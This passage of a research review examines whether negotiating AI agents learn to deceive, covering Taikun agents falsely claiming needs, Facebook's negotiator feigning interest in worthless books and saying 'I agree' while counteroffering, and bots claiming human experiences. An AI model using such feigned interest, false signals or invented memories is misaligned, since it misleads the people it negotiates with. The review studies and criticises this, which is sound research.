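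Efstathiou tested the agent trained without penalties against these partners. It won less often when a contradiction lost it the game, and the two versions that looked beyond the current round were the most effective. When a contradiction only ended trading, the results moved towards an even split, since chance decided the rest of the game. The agent had often offered wheat for rock while claiming to need wheat, so a detector of this kind had many contradictions to find. He did not retrain the agent against the new partners, so the results don't show whether it would have become honest or learned to lie without contradicting itself.

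### Whether the partner had reason to believe

The main limitation of these experiments is that the designers wrote the three statements and programmed the partner to act on them. The agent had to discover when each statement was useful, but it did not have to invent a misleading message. The Facebook negotiator later did so when it composed its own requests.

Efstathiou and Lemon reply that a sensible player might well act like the gullible partner. Someone who hears "I really need rock" has to choose between pursuing their own goal and keeping rock from a rival, and may not know which works better. To show that either choice can work, Efstathiou and Lemon trained the agent, without its three statements, against partners that always refused to give one resource and traded the other two at random.

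A partner that never gave wheat lost to the agent by 50.015% to 47.9%, slightly better than the strict rule-based partner had done. One that never gave rock did somewhat worse, losing by 53.375% to 44.525%, and one that never gave sheep lost by 62.21% to 35.13%. Withholding wheat or rock from a rival who asks for it is therefore a defensible strategy, but withholding sheep, which the lie about sheep encourages, is a bad one.

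The reply explains why a partner might believe the claim once, but not why it would keep believing the agent for 1.5 million games, during which acting on the claims reduced the partner's own share of wins from 45.555% to 39.755%. Taikun's partner could not learn, but one that learned from its losses could have recovered most of them by ignoring the claims, as receivers do in the theory of cheap talk.

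Efstathiou had ten students play 60 games of Taikun against the trained agents. Each student played three games against the agent that made claims and three against the one that didn't, without knowing which was which. The agent that made claims won 15 of its 30 games, and the other won 16 of its 30.

Nine of the ten students thought the first agent lied at least some of the time. Seven called it confusing, which Efstathiou takes as a sign that its claims worked. The win rates don't support that, although 30 games per agent are too few to detect a ten-point advantage in a game so dependent on luck. Many students also stopped trading once they noticed that doing nothing won about half the time, which left an agent little to gain by misleading them. The gullible partner was still partly realistic, since three of the six students who answered a question about it said the claims had made them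 wonder whether to change their strategy.

### Honest and dishonest traders

The next experiment, in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2015), removed the special statements and switched to a two-player trading exercise based on Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect five kinds of resource and use them to build roads, settlements and cities. The agent had seven proposals to collect the two wheat and three rocks needed to build a city. Its partner had unlimited resources and answered only yes or no.

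In this version, the partner becomes less willing to give up a resource each time the agent asks for it. Each time the agent offers a resource, the partner assumes it is worth less and becomes more willing to part with it. The shifts are small. Each resource starts at 20%, and an ordinary one-for-one offer moves that figure by 4 points.

Efstathiou and Lemon trained an honest agent and a dishonest one. The honest agent could ask only for wheat and rock, which it needed, and could offer only what it held, so it had 17 possible moves. The dishonest agent had 41 because it could also ask for things it did not need and offer things it did not have. If the partner accepted an offer the agent could not fulfill, the agent backed out. A third agent followed a hand-written strategy of offering spare resources for needed ones, without regard to the effect on the partner.

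Efstathiou reports that after 3 million training games, the honest agent reached its goal in 35.8% of test games, the dishonest agent in 36.2%, and the hand-written strategy in 25.3%. The dishonest agent learned to lie often, but being able to lie barely helped it reach its goal, and its lead over the honest agent is small enough to be chance.

The honest agent did so well partly because its rules restricted individual offers but not the impression a series of offers created. It mostly offered wheat or rock that it held and needed, because offering a resource made the partner more willing to give it back later. Each offer was genuine, but the partner was programmed to take it as a sign that the agent placed little value on that resource. This is close to the reverse of feigned interest, since the agent feigned indifference to what it wanted.

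Learning about the partner helped much more. In *Learning Better Trading Dialogue Policies by Inferring Opponent Preferences* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2016), the partner secretly picked something to build at the start of each game and accepted or refused trades accordingly. Nothing the agent said could change that goal. An agent that kept no record of the partner's answers succeeded in 28.1% of games. Recording which resources the partner had accepted raised this to 44.2%, and also recording refusals raised it to 52.5%. A more detailed record of which resources the partner preferred over others did no better, even with twenty times as much training.

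The 24-point gain from tracking preferences is far larger than the 0.4-point difference between the dishonest and honest agents. The two experiments used different partners, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a trading agent can gain a lot from understanding its partner without misleading it. Knowing what a partner wants can also make deception easier, but this experiment could not test that.

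The advantage disappeared in the complete four-player game. The agent that tracked both acceptances and refusals won 25.19% of 50,000 games against three programs with hand-written strategies. Four equally skilled players would each win 25% on average. No people took part in these trials.

### Agents for the full game of Settlers of Catan

The Heriot-Watt researchers were part of a larger project on strategic conversation. In *Opponent Modelling for Optimising Strategic Dialogue* (2012), Rieser, Lemon and Keizer had described the project's aim as learning strategies "such as deception and information hiding" from the conversations people had while playing the game. But the project's strongest trading agent had no moves designed for either.

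Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of states with a neural network. The network takes in 160 numbers describing the board and the agent's resources and estimates the value of 70 possible offers and three replies: accept, reject or make a counteroffer. The reward comes from points scored in the game. The agent can offer only resources it holds, so it can't make the false offers the dishonest trader used, and it can't say anything like "I really need sheep". At most it could mislead by asking for something it didn't want or by rejecting a trade that suited it.

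The reward-trained agent won 53.36% of 10,000 test games against three rule-based programs. An agent trained to imitate the trades people make won 27.36% against the same programs. The reward-trained agent also completed more trades per game, about 343, compared with about 282 for the rule-based agent and 270 for the imitating agent. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues attribute this to its accepting more of the offers it received. They did not report any deceptive strategy, and they tested the agent only against other programs.

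People played against a version of this agent two years later. For *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (2017), Keizer, Guhe and colleagues recruited experienced players online. Each person played one full game against three copies of the same program and negotiated trades by typed chat. The researchers excluded games in which the person never negotiated, which left 62 games across five types of program.

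The human players won 2 of 11 games (18.2%) against the reward-trained agent and 4 of 9 (44.4%) against the one trained on human trades. Each person faced three copies of the agent, so a human of equal skill would win 25% of games on average. Keizer and colleagues conclude that the reward-trained agent outperformed people, but warn that the sample is too small for strong claims about the relative strength of the programs. If all players were equally skilled, humans would win two or fewer of 11 games about 45% of the time, so even the evidence that the agent was better than its human opponents is weak.

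Two of the five programs used persuasion, such as telling a player that a trade would supply the wheat they needed to build a settlement immediately. The researchers had written these arguments and the rules for choosing among them by hand, so their effect isn't evidence of what agents learn from a reward. People won 4 of 15 games (26.7%) against the better of the two programs and 5 of 17 (29.4%) against the same program without the arguments. None of the five programs could make either of the Taikun statements that the agent had favoured or the false offers of the dishonest trader.

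## The Facebook negotiator that feigned interest in worthless items

The negotiator that Lewis and colleagues built at Facebook produced English one word at a time, whereas the Taikun agent chose from ready-made statements. The Facebook negotiator therefore either composed its misleading messages itself or picked them up from the people whose dialogues it had imitated. Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". Their main published evidence is a single short conversation about books and hats.

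### The game and the human dialogues

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and divide them by exchanging typed messages. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. Every type of item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. When one of them signals that they have a deal, each separately records who gets what. Each player then scores the value of the items they get, unless the records conflict, in which case both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, and both score zero.

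These rules make worthless items useful in bargaining. If books are worth nothing to one player, they must be worth something to the other, so giving them up always benefits the partner. A player can't see how much the partner gains, but a program trained on thousands of these games could learn that the partner always gains something.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers received 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. A typical dialogue had between six and seven turns of about eight words each. The pairs agreed in 80.1% of dialogues, and the average score was 6.0. The dialogues covered 2,236 combinations of items and values, and the researchers kept 252 of these for testing.

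### Imitation, then reward

For imitation training, Lewis and colleagues turned each dialogue into two examples, one from each player's side. They used a recurrent neural network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Given the items and one player's values, the network learned to predict what both players wrote and how they divided the items. Because it learned both sides, it could later simulate a whole conversation.

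The resulting model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In an example from *Deal of No Deal*, Lewis's slides for a talk about the project, a partner says "I'll take everything" and the model replies "Sounds good to me!"

In reward training, one copy of this model learned by negotiating with another copy that stayed fixed. After each dialogue, the update weighted the learning agent's words by the formula given earlier, which gives less weight to words further from the end. The reward was the number of points the agent had won. Suppose the agent asks for some worthless books, gives them up, and finishes with 10 points when its average so far is 7. Its last word gets a weight of 3, but a word thirty places earlier, probably in its opening request, gets about 0.6.

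The opening request therefore becomes a little more likely even if it did not contribute to the good deal. Over many dialogues this should even out, because a useless request will come before bad deals as often as good ones. But Lewis and colleagues used only 4,086 simulated conversations, compared with 1.5 million games for the Taikun agent. The signal for an opening move was weak, and their agent had few conversations from which to learn whether a subtle one worked.

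After every four reward updates, the researchers made one imitation update on the human dialogues to keep the agent's English intact. They also kept the partner fixed for the same reason. The slides include examples of output without such precautions, such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated many times.

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the researchers only adjusted the bots' training, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and that the work continued. Newspapers had instead reported in 2017 that the bots had invented their own language and that Facebook had shut them down in fear.

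### Choosing a message by simulating the rest of the conversation

Lewis and colleagues also gave the agent a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the agent generates ten candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines, and scores each simulation by the points it would get from the final division. It reduces that score if the two sides might record different divisions, since a mismatch earns nothing. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score.

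In a simplified example from the slides, a partner offers the agent one book and wants to keep the rest. If the agent replies "Great deal, thanks!", both simulated continuations end with 2 points. If it says it needs all three hats, the partner gives in in one simulation, which earns the agent 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, which earns it 6. The second reply averages 7.5 points, so the agent demands the hats.

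Rollouts require no further training, so the researchers could add them to both the imitation model and the reward-trained one. They expected this kind of planning to allow deception. They reasoned that a deceptive message would be improbable under the imitation model, because the people in the data were "generally honest", but might still lead to a high score.

Planning can make a rare tactic common. If the model has a 5% chance of generating a request for worthless items, at least one of ten candidates will contain such a request about 40% of the time. If that request always has the best average, the agent will use the tactic eight times as often as it would without planning, even though no reward has changed the network. Because each average comes from only five simulations, an odd message will also sometimes win by luck.

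### Results against the imitation model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the agent against the imitation model and then against people on Mechanical Turk. Each pair of scores in the table is the agent's average followed by its partner's, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Scores against the imitation model | Deals with the imitation model | Scores against people | Deals with people | Agent's score per deal with people |
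|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Against the imitation model, reward training and rollouts each helped a great deal, and the combination did best. Against people, who were harder to beat, reward training alone lowered the agent's average score from 4.7 to 4.3, and only rollouts without reward training raised it, to 5.2. The combined agent averaged 4.6 and was the only one to outscore its human partners, who averaged 4.2. In completed deals it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1, but so many negotiations failed that both overall averages were low.

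Lewis and colleagues say that their reward-trained agents outperformed the imitation model in negotiations with people. The agents did do better in the deals they completed, and they scored higher relative to their partners, but their average number of points, which they were trained to maximise, was no higher. The researchers don't report how many dialogues with people these averages are based on, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

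### Why people refused deals that the simulated partner accepted

Hard bargaining seemed to carry no risk in training. As the agents became more demanding, the imitation model's agreement rate rose from 87.9% to 94.4%, while people's fell from 76.5% to 57.2%. The combined agent earned 8.0 points per deal, so it needed to close about 59% of its negotiations to match the imitation model's average of 4.7, and it fell just short.

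The fixed partner had learned from dialogues that mostly ended in agreement, and it tended to give in when pressed. Lewis and colleagues report that their agents often rephrased the same demand each turn, which worked better against this partner than against people. One dialogue in the slides shows how a person might respond. The agent writes "I will take the balls and hat" four times in a row. Meanwhile, its partner makes an offer, states what they need, asks whether the agent is reading their messages, and finally writes "No deal". Later researchers tried to correct this stubbornness by changing the reward or the partner.

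Lewis and colleagues conclude that people often preferred scoring zero to giving in to an uncompromising opponent. The pay may also have influenced them. If the people who tested the agents worked on the same terms as those who supplied the dialogues, only a perfect score earned a bonus, so a worker who turned down 6 points lost no money. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, criticise this bonus scheme because it encouraged workers to finish quickly. They paid 20 cents per point in their own version of the game.

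Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings, since a deal counted only if both sides recorded the same division. The combined agent often started messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this because messages that start with "I agree" often come near the end of the human dialogues, and partners rarely reply with more bargaining. If so, the agent would have learned to use the phrase to get its counteroffers accepted.

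They describe the habit as a language error. If their explanation is right, the habit also looks a lot like learned deception, because the agent falsely signalled agreement for the expected effect on its partner. The signal is arguably more misleading than a request for unwanted books, and it had a clear drawback when the partner was a person.

The researchers told participants that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realise that they weren't. This false belief came from the experimenters, not from anything the agent had learned. It may have affected the results, since someone might refuse a bad offer to punish a stubborn person but not bother to punish a program. The refusal rates therefore may not apply to people who know they are negotiating with a machine.

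### The dialogue about four worthless books

The paper's example of feigned interest comes from a conversation between the combined agent and a person. They had seven items to divide.

| Item | Number | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent began by offering the ball in return for everything else, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, saying that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 to the person's 6.

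Lewis and colleagues argue that the agent's initial interest in the books allowed it to compromise later without losing any points. For the person, the offer had improved from 2 points to 6, so they might have concluded that the agent had made a real sacrifice.

The agent said nothing false. It did need the hats, and it never said that it valued the books. Any deception was in what the first offer implied. The person made the only false statement in the conversation, about the ball, which was worth 2 points to them, although they may have meant only that it wasn't enough.

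The agent might have won the same deal with an honest opening. If it had started by asking for the hats and offering everything else, the person could have accepted 6 points or held out for one of the hats, which would have given them 8 points and the agent 5. The agent's actual opening offered them 2 points, which may have made them more willing to settle for 6. Feigned interest would be expected to work this way, but one conversation can't show that it did, because nobody knows how the same person would have responded to the honest offer.

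Another dialogue in the paper shows that the combined agent could get the same result without the tactic. In that game, a book was worth 6 points to the agent, a hat was worth 4, and three balls were worth nothing. The agent offered all the balls at once and asked only for the book and the hat. The person asked for the book instead. The agent replied "Ok", repeated its original demand, and got it, again scoring 10 to the person's 6. These are the only two dialogues in the paper in which some items were worth nothing to the agent, and they aren't a controlled comparison because the items and the person were different.

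The first dialogue could also be the result of simple greed. An agent that always asks for nearly everything, whatever its values, and then retreats to the items it wants would have sent much the same messages. The agent's reward gave it no reason to leave the books out of its first offer, because it would score 10 with or without them. The request counts as feigned interest in the sense used here only if the agent asked for the books because conceding them later would help it get the hats.

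The agent also did not need to reason about what the person believed. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another's beliefs and that children develop relatively late. Their planning method only simulates possible messages and adds up the points at the end. It would choose the greedy opening if the simulated conversations that followed scored well, whether the partner accepted immediately or refused and then took the second offer. Under a functional definition of deception, the agent could still have deceived the person, but only if the tactic worked because of the false impression.

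Lewis presents another example under a heading that calls the models "apparently deliberately deceptive". In it, one type of item is worth 10 points and two types are worth nothing. One side asks for a ball and two hats, the other wants a book and three hats, and the first side settles for the ball and one hat. If the ball was worth the 10 points, the first side gave up a worthless hat as if it were a concession. But it also kept a worthless hat, so it may simply have asked for more than it needed.

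### How to count feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues report finding "numerous cases" of feigned interest but don't say how many, or how many dialogues they searched. They also don't say how often the imitation model or the people in the dataset feigned interest. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether training for points made the tactic more common. In their announcement on Facebook's engineering blog, they say that the agent discovered the tactic itself, but also that people use it regularly. Finding out whether the agent learned it from people would require checking the human dialogues.

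The examples don't separate the effects of reward training and rollouts either, because all three dialogues printed in the paper come from the agent that used both. One measurement suggests that rollouts did more to change what the agent said. The researchers had each version of the agent rank 2,083 human messages, and recorded the position of the message a person had actually sent. The average position was 522 for the imitation model, 518 with reward training and 844 with rollouts. This is weak evidence, because rollouts rank messages by expected points, and that ranking is bound to differ from one based on how likely a person is to say something.

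The data and code are public in Facebook Research's *end-to-end-negotiator* repository, so other researchers could make the missing comparison. They could run all four versions against the same fixed partner on the 252 test scenarios, keep the dialogues in which the agent had items worth nothing to it, and count how often it asked for those items early and gave them up in the final deal. The 526 human dialogues from the same scenarios would provide the rate for people. If reward training taught the tactic, the reward-trained agent should use it more often than the imitation model when both run without rollouts.

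A higher rate could still result from greed. To test for that, researchers could restart each conversation with the worthless items removed from the agent's first request and see whether it ended up with fewer points. They could also retrain the agent with a partner that knows its values, as in the earlier test for the seller. An agent that had asked for the books only to create a false impression should then stop asking for them, but a greedy one might not.

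No one appears to have published such a count. To study negotiators with misstated preferences, *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) had to create them by swapping each negotiator's top two preferences. The paper explains that neither this dataset nor another one it used provides people's true preferences separately from their declared ones.

Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play the same negotiation game against itself in ten rounds of 500 games. After each round, they trained it on the dialogues in which it had scored above average. Its average score in self-play rose from 0.4 to 5.8. GPT-4 then checked each message for lies about an item's value, proposals for impossible divisions, and contradictions of earlier agreements. The share of messages with at least one of these faults fell from 27% to 6%.

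Liao and colleagues contrast this with an increase in lying that they say Lewis and colleagues found after self-play, but Lewis and colleagues reported no rate of lying before or after training. The fall from 27% to 6% also doesn't show that rewards made GPT-3.5 more honest, because the figure combines lies with mistakes. It fell by a similar amount, from 24% to 4%, in a cooperative version where both players received the sum of their points and had no reason to lie. Most of the faults were therefore probably mistakes that the model learned to avoid. The figure also excludes feigned interest like that in the book dialogue, because asking for a worthless item isn't one of the three faults.

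In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on four tasks, including this game. A separate language model judged 39.5% of messages in the game to be deceptive, the highest share of any task. But the game scored lowest of the four on the researchers' preferred measure, which compares the listener's beliefs with the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own points lowered that score further. The researchers didn't train any model on rewards from this game, so the results can't show what such training would teach.

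Their measure of belief is the change in the total error of the listener's beliefs from the start to the end of the conversation, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. It could easily miss feigned interest. Suppose the person in the book dialogue initially gives a 50% chance that the agent values each type of item. The agent actually values only hats, so the errors add up to 1.5. After the first offer, the person might give a 90% chance for books, 90% for hats and 10% for the ball. The belief about books is now much further from the truth, but the total error has fallen to 1.1 because the other two beliefs have improved.

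By the end, the person may have guessed that the agent cares mostly about hats. If their estimates are 40% for books, 90% for hats and 20% for the ball, the total error is 0.7, and the conversation counts as informative. To detect feigned interest with this kind of measure, researchers would have to track the person's belief about the worthless item separately and record it before the agent gives the item up.

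## What people do in the dialogues the agents learn from

An agent trained first to imitate people and then to earn rewards could learn deception at either stage. Lewis and colleagues attribute it to the rewards, saying that their agents learned to deceive "simply by trying to achieve their goals" and that the people in their data were generally honest. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (2021), a paper on the ethics of negotiating chatbots, instead says that such agents can learn deception "from human negotiators". As evidence, it cites the same passage in which Lewis and colleagues attribute the deception to the agents' goals.

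Neither paper counts how often people misled each other. Even if only one in a hundred of the roughly 38,000 messages in the human dialogues was misleading, the model had about 380 examples to imitate, though imitation tends to miss rare behaviour. The ethics paper says acceptable lies are likely to be so rare in human dialogue that a model may not learn them well, and proposes reward training to make up for this.

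Lewis and colleagues doubled the network's scores before picking each word, which squares the odds between any two words and would have made rare tactics rarer. If people chose one word over another 19 times out of 20, the imitation model would pick the less common word only about once in 360 times. So if the agents feigned interest more often than people did, imitation alone would be an unlikely explanation.

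Imitating human dialogues and training on reward can each produce false statements without the other. The Taikun agents had no human dialogues to imitate, and some still learned from their reward to claim falsely that they needed sheep. The two stages can also combine, as when the Facebook negotiator said "I agree" misleadingly. It probably picked up the words from people who used them sincerely, then learned the misleading use from its reward.

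To test whether a deceptive tactic comes from human examples or from reward, researchers could train one imitation model on all the human dialogues and another on only the dialogues without misleading messages. They would then train a copy of each model with reward, using the filtered data for any further imitation updates to the second. If the second model started using the tactic after reward training, the reward was enough to produce it. If only the models trained on the full data used it, they needed the human examples. If the first imitation model already used the tactic and reward training made it more common, that would mean the model learned it from people and the reward amplified it.

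Lewis and colleagues found 76% of the imitation model's self-play messages word for word in the training data, but such matches don't show whether the agents learned deception from people. The same request for books can be honest from someone who values books and misleading from someone who doesn't, so researchers would have to compare each message with the speaker's values.

### Counts of lies in human bargaining

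Few negotiation datasets label misleading messages. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,030 negotiations between people who played neighbours at a campsite. Each pair divided three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. The researchers randomly ranked the three items for each player, and a package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. They paid each player $2 plus 8.33 cents per point.

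Three annotators labelled 396 of the dialogues with nine strategies, such as small talk, claiming a need and playing down the partner's needs. The labels don't show whether a statement is true. A claim to badly need firewood gets the label "self-need" whether firewood is first or last in the speaker's ranking.

In a sample dialogue from the paper, one participant ranked water last and had written beforehand, "We don't drink water that often." When the partner asked for water, this participant replied that it was "a little important to us too" and suggested getting more food in return. The participant then offered all the water for all the food, and eventually settled for three units of firewood and two of food. The deal gave this participant 22 points and the partner 19.

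This remark looks like feigned interest, but it may have been true, since each package of water was worth 3 points to the participant. Every item in CaSiNo is worth something to every participant, so no one can feign interest in an item that is worthless to them. The annotators labelled the remark "coordination", their term for working together towards a deal.

Researchers could count misstated preferences in CaSiNo because they know each participant's assigned ranking. *NegotiationToM* (2024), a test of whether language models can follow what negotiators want and believe, provides much of the data needed. Five graduate students read 395 of the dialogues and marked what each participant seemed to want and seemed to believe about the other's wishes. Comparing the apparent wishes with the assigned rankings would show how often people gave a false impression.

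Such a count would partly reflect how the researchers collected the dialogues. Chawla and colleagues showed every participant a training video whose advice included starting with high offers. If an agent learned from these dialogues to ask for too much and give way later, the video would be part of the reason.

Researchers have counted lies directly in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances in private and often break them. Peskov and colleagues published the messages from 12 games in 2020. Senders marked each message as the truth or a lie when they sent it, and recipients marked which they thought it was (*It Takes Two to Negotiate*, 2023). According to *PU-Lie* (2025), about 4.5% of the 17,289 messages were lies, or roughly 65 per game. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies into categories and found that fewer than 1.7% of all messages were false proposals about play,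 so most of the lies were of other kinds.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of games between people and Meta's Cicero, found a similar overall rate of lying. The human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies.

These figures include only messages that senders considered lies, so they would miss an inflated opening demand that a player considered ordinary haggling. Diplomacy also gives people more reason to betray each other than a campsite negotiation does, so the rate may not apply to other bargaining data. Still, the games show that people can lie dozens of times per game even when over 95% of their messages are honest.

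### Appeals and promises in the charity dialogues

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) presents PersuasionForGood, a dataset of 1,017 conversations in which one Mechanical Turk worker asked another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The researchers assigned the roles at random and gave the persuaders strategy tips with example sentences. The workers being persuaded knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Afterwards, both sides privately entered a donation. Of the workers being persuaded, 545 (54%) gave something, as did 424 of the persuaders (42%).

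Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the dialogues according to ten persuasion strategies. The last column of the table comes from a regression that predicts whether the other person donated. A positive number means the strategy was associated with a higher chance of donating.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Times used | Association with donating |
|---|---|---|---|
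| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | 325 | 0.06 |
| Emotional appeal | Tells stories or arouses empathy, anger or guilt | 237 | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or website | 779 | −0.11 |
| Foot in the door | Starts with a small request | 134 | 0.06 |
| Self-modelling | Says they will donate too | 150 | −0.02 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | 91 | 0.36 |
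| Donation information | Explains how donating works | 362 | 0.31 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the other person knows the charity | 167 | 0.11 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks what they think of it | 180 | −0.004 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about their own experience | 151 | 0.02 |

Only donation information had a statistically significant association with donating. If the regression counted uses, each additional use was associated with about 1.36 times the odds of donating, equivalent to an increase from a 54% chance to about 62%. Personal stories had a larger coefficient, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Chance could also explain the result for donation information, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time even if no strategy mattered.

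The paper's abstract mentions strategies that led to "a greater amount of donation", but in their analysis Wang and colleagues recorded only whether each person gave anything, because the donations were very unevenly distributed. Their results therefore don't show that any strategy was associated with larger donations.

The results also don't show that explaining how to donate persuades people. In the paper's sample dialogue, the persuader says the research team will pass on the money. The other person says this sounds great and asks whether the donation comes out of their pay. The persuader's answer counts as another use of donation information, although the person was evidently interested already. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people's interest may lead to the explanation, rather than result from it.

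Persuaders may also use more appeals on people who resist, which would bias the results in the opposite direction and make a useful appeal look useless. Similarly, negotiators in CaSiNo who appealed to fairness or to other people's needs tended to score lower, as did their partners, but people may turn to such appeals because talks are already going badly. To find out which strategies work, researchers would have to assign strategies at random as well as roles.

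PersuasionForGood also contains promises that researchers can check. In the labelled dialogues, 236 people agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Wang and colleagues report the 88 as 43%, although 88 out of 236 is 37%. Some of these people may have changed their minds rather than lied. Either way, an agent trained to get promises in the chat would receive a reward for all 88 conversations.

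The persuaders' promises are just as easy to check, because the dataset includes their own donations. Persuaders used self-modelling 150 times, with sentences such as "I will match your donation." Wang and colleagues don't report how many persuaders kept their word.

### True stories that become false

A model trained to imitate the persuaders will also learn to claim personal experiences it has not had. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a dialogue from the corpus in which a persuader argues that every child should have access to education. When the other person asks whether the persuader grew up with the proper resources, the persuader replies, "I went through the public education system", and adds that the school district was one of the better ones. Asked later about their own giving, the persuader describes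 rounding up their grocery bill for whatever charity the store is supporting.

As far as anyone knows, all of this was true. But a bot that has learned to imitate the persuader may also say that it went to a public school when someone asks about its childhood. The sentence is then false because "I" refers to a program. The bot can learn to say it without any reward and from a persuader who told the truth, so filtering lies out of the data would not remove the sentence.

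The bot's claim misleads anyone who believes it, but it isn't yet deception under the definition used here. Training made the sentence likely because a person had said it, regardless of whether anyone would believe it from a bot. Reward training could change that. If donors gave more to a bot that seemed to have had a childhood like theirs, training would reinforce invented school memories because donors believed them. Researchers could check this by repeating the training with partners who know they are talking to a program, just as they could check the seller that overstates its cost by using partners who know the true cost.

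Promises have the same problem, because a bot that offers to match someone's donation has no money to give unless its operator provides some. The CaSiNo dialogues are less clear-cut. One participant argued for more food by saying "we got kids on this trip". The camping trip was imaginary and both players knew it, so the person who wrote the sentence was already playing a role. It would mislead people only if a bot used it outside the game.

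### Whether a bluff wrongs anyone

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that a negotiating agent need not avoid every falsehood that people use. It holds that a lie is unethical when it breaches a trust that the speaker invited. In its example, a used-car dealer falsely says the customer can't buy the car for less than $25,000 in the area, and the customer falsely says her budget is $20,000. Neither expects the other to tell the truth about price, so neither has breached any trust. But if the dealer falsely says that a mechanic recently certified the airbags, he has invited the customer to rely on him, and the lie wrongs her.

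The paper adds that refusing to bluff can hurt both sides. In its example, a car dealer truthfully says that $32,000 is his lowest price. The customer assumes he will go lower, offers $26,000, and leaves feeling slighted. This supports bluffing only if the customer would have paid $32,000, since otherwise there was no deal to lose.

A simple economic model makes the argument more precise. A company gains by exaggerating as long as buyers give its claims some weight. If each extra dollar of exaggeration raises the buyer's estimate by 50 cents, the company will exaggerate until another dollar of exaggeration would cost it 50 cents in lost reputation. As in the theory of cheap talk, the exaggeration misleads only buyers who don't expect it, so the argument doesn't excuse bluffing to newcomers.

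The defence of bluffing also assumes that the customer has consented, at least implicitly, to hearing false statements about price. That consent depends on local custom. According to the paper, a chatbot may lie about price in the United States but not in Scandinavia, on the assumption that people there expect more openness. A bot trained on American dialogues could therefore wrong a Swedish customer with a bluff that would be acceptable in the United States.

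It is also less clear that people consent to false statements about each other's priorities. In CaSiNo, two people with different priorities can both do well by trading, but only if they work out who wants what. A false claim about priorities can hide a trade that would have helped both.

Another objection is that a custom that lets both sides bluff mostly helps whoever bluffs better. Chawla and colleagues cite research finding that the average person is bad at negotiating, whereas an agent may have practised in thousands of simulated conversations. Expecting lies doesn't make people good at spotting them. In the Diplomacy games with Cicero, the human players told each other 45 lies and recognised only five, while wrongly suspecting 157 other messages.

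Defenders of bluffing can reply that car dealers have always had more practice than their customers, and that few people think this makes haggling wrong. A critic who objects only to bluffing by machines would have to argue that the gap in skill is now much larger, or that it matters when one company uses the same expert negotiator on every customer at once.

Someone who doesn't know she is talking to a machine can't take its skill into account when she decides whether to bargain. Chawla and colleagues and Wang and colleagues recommend telling people when they are talking to a machine. But on the trust-based view, telling them may not make a bluff acceptable. The ethics paper concedes that people might trust a chatbot on every subject, including price, and that a chatbot gives none of the facial cues that warn people to be careful. If customers trust machines more than salespeople, a bluff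 becomes harder to justify once they know a machine is making it. The paper proposes measuring this trust by asking people how surprised they would be to learn that the seller, human or chatbot, had offered someone else a lower price.

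## Honesty before and after training on deal value

If reward training makes an agent less honest, the same model should mislead its partner more after training than before. Lewis and colleagues never published that comparison for the Facebook negotiator. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made the comparison in May 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model trained to get the best price it could for groceries. The trained model got much better prices and scored lower on honesty, but it is less clear that the dishonesty caused the better prices.

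### Haggling over rice and salt

The experiments use everyday products such as rice, table salt and bananas. Before each negotiation, a program randomly draws a reservation price for each side, always giving the buyer the higher one, so some price would benefit both. In each round, the buyer and seller each submit an offer and a short message at the same time. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint. If they run out of rounds, both get nothing.

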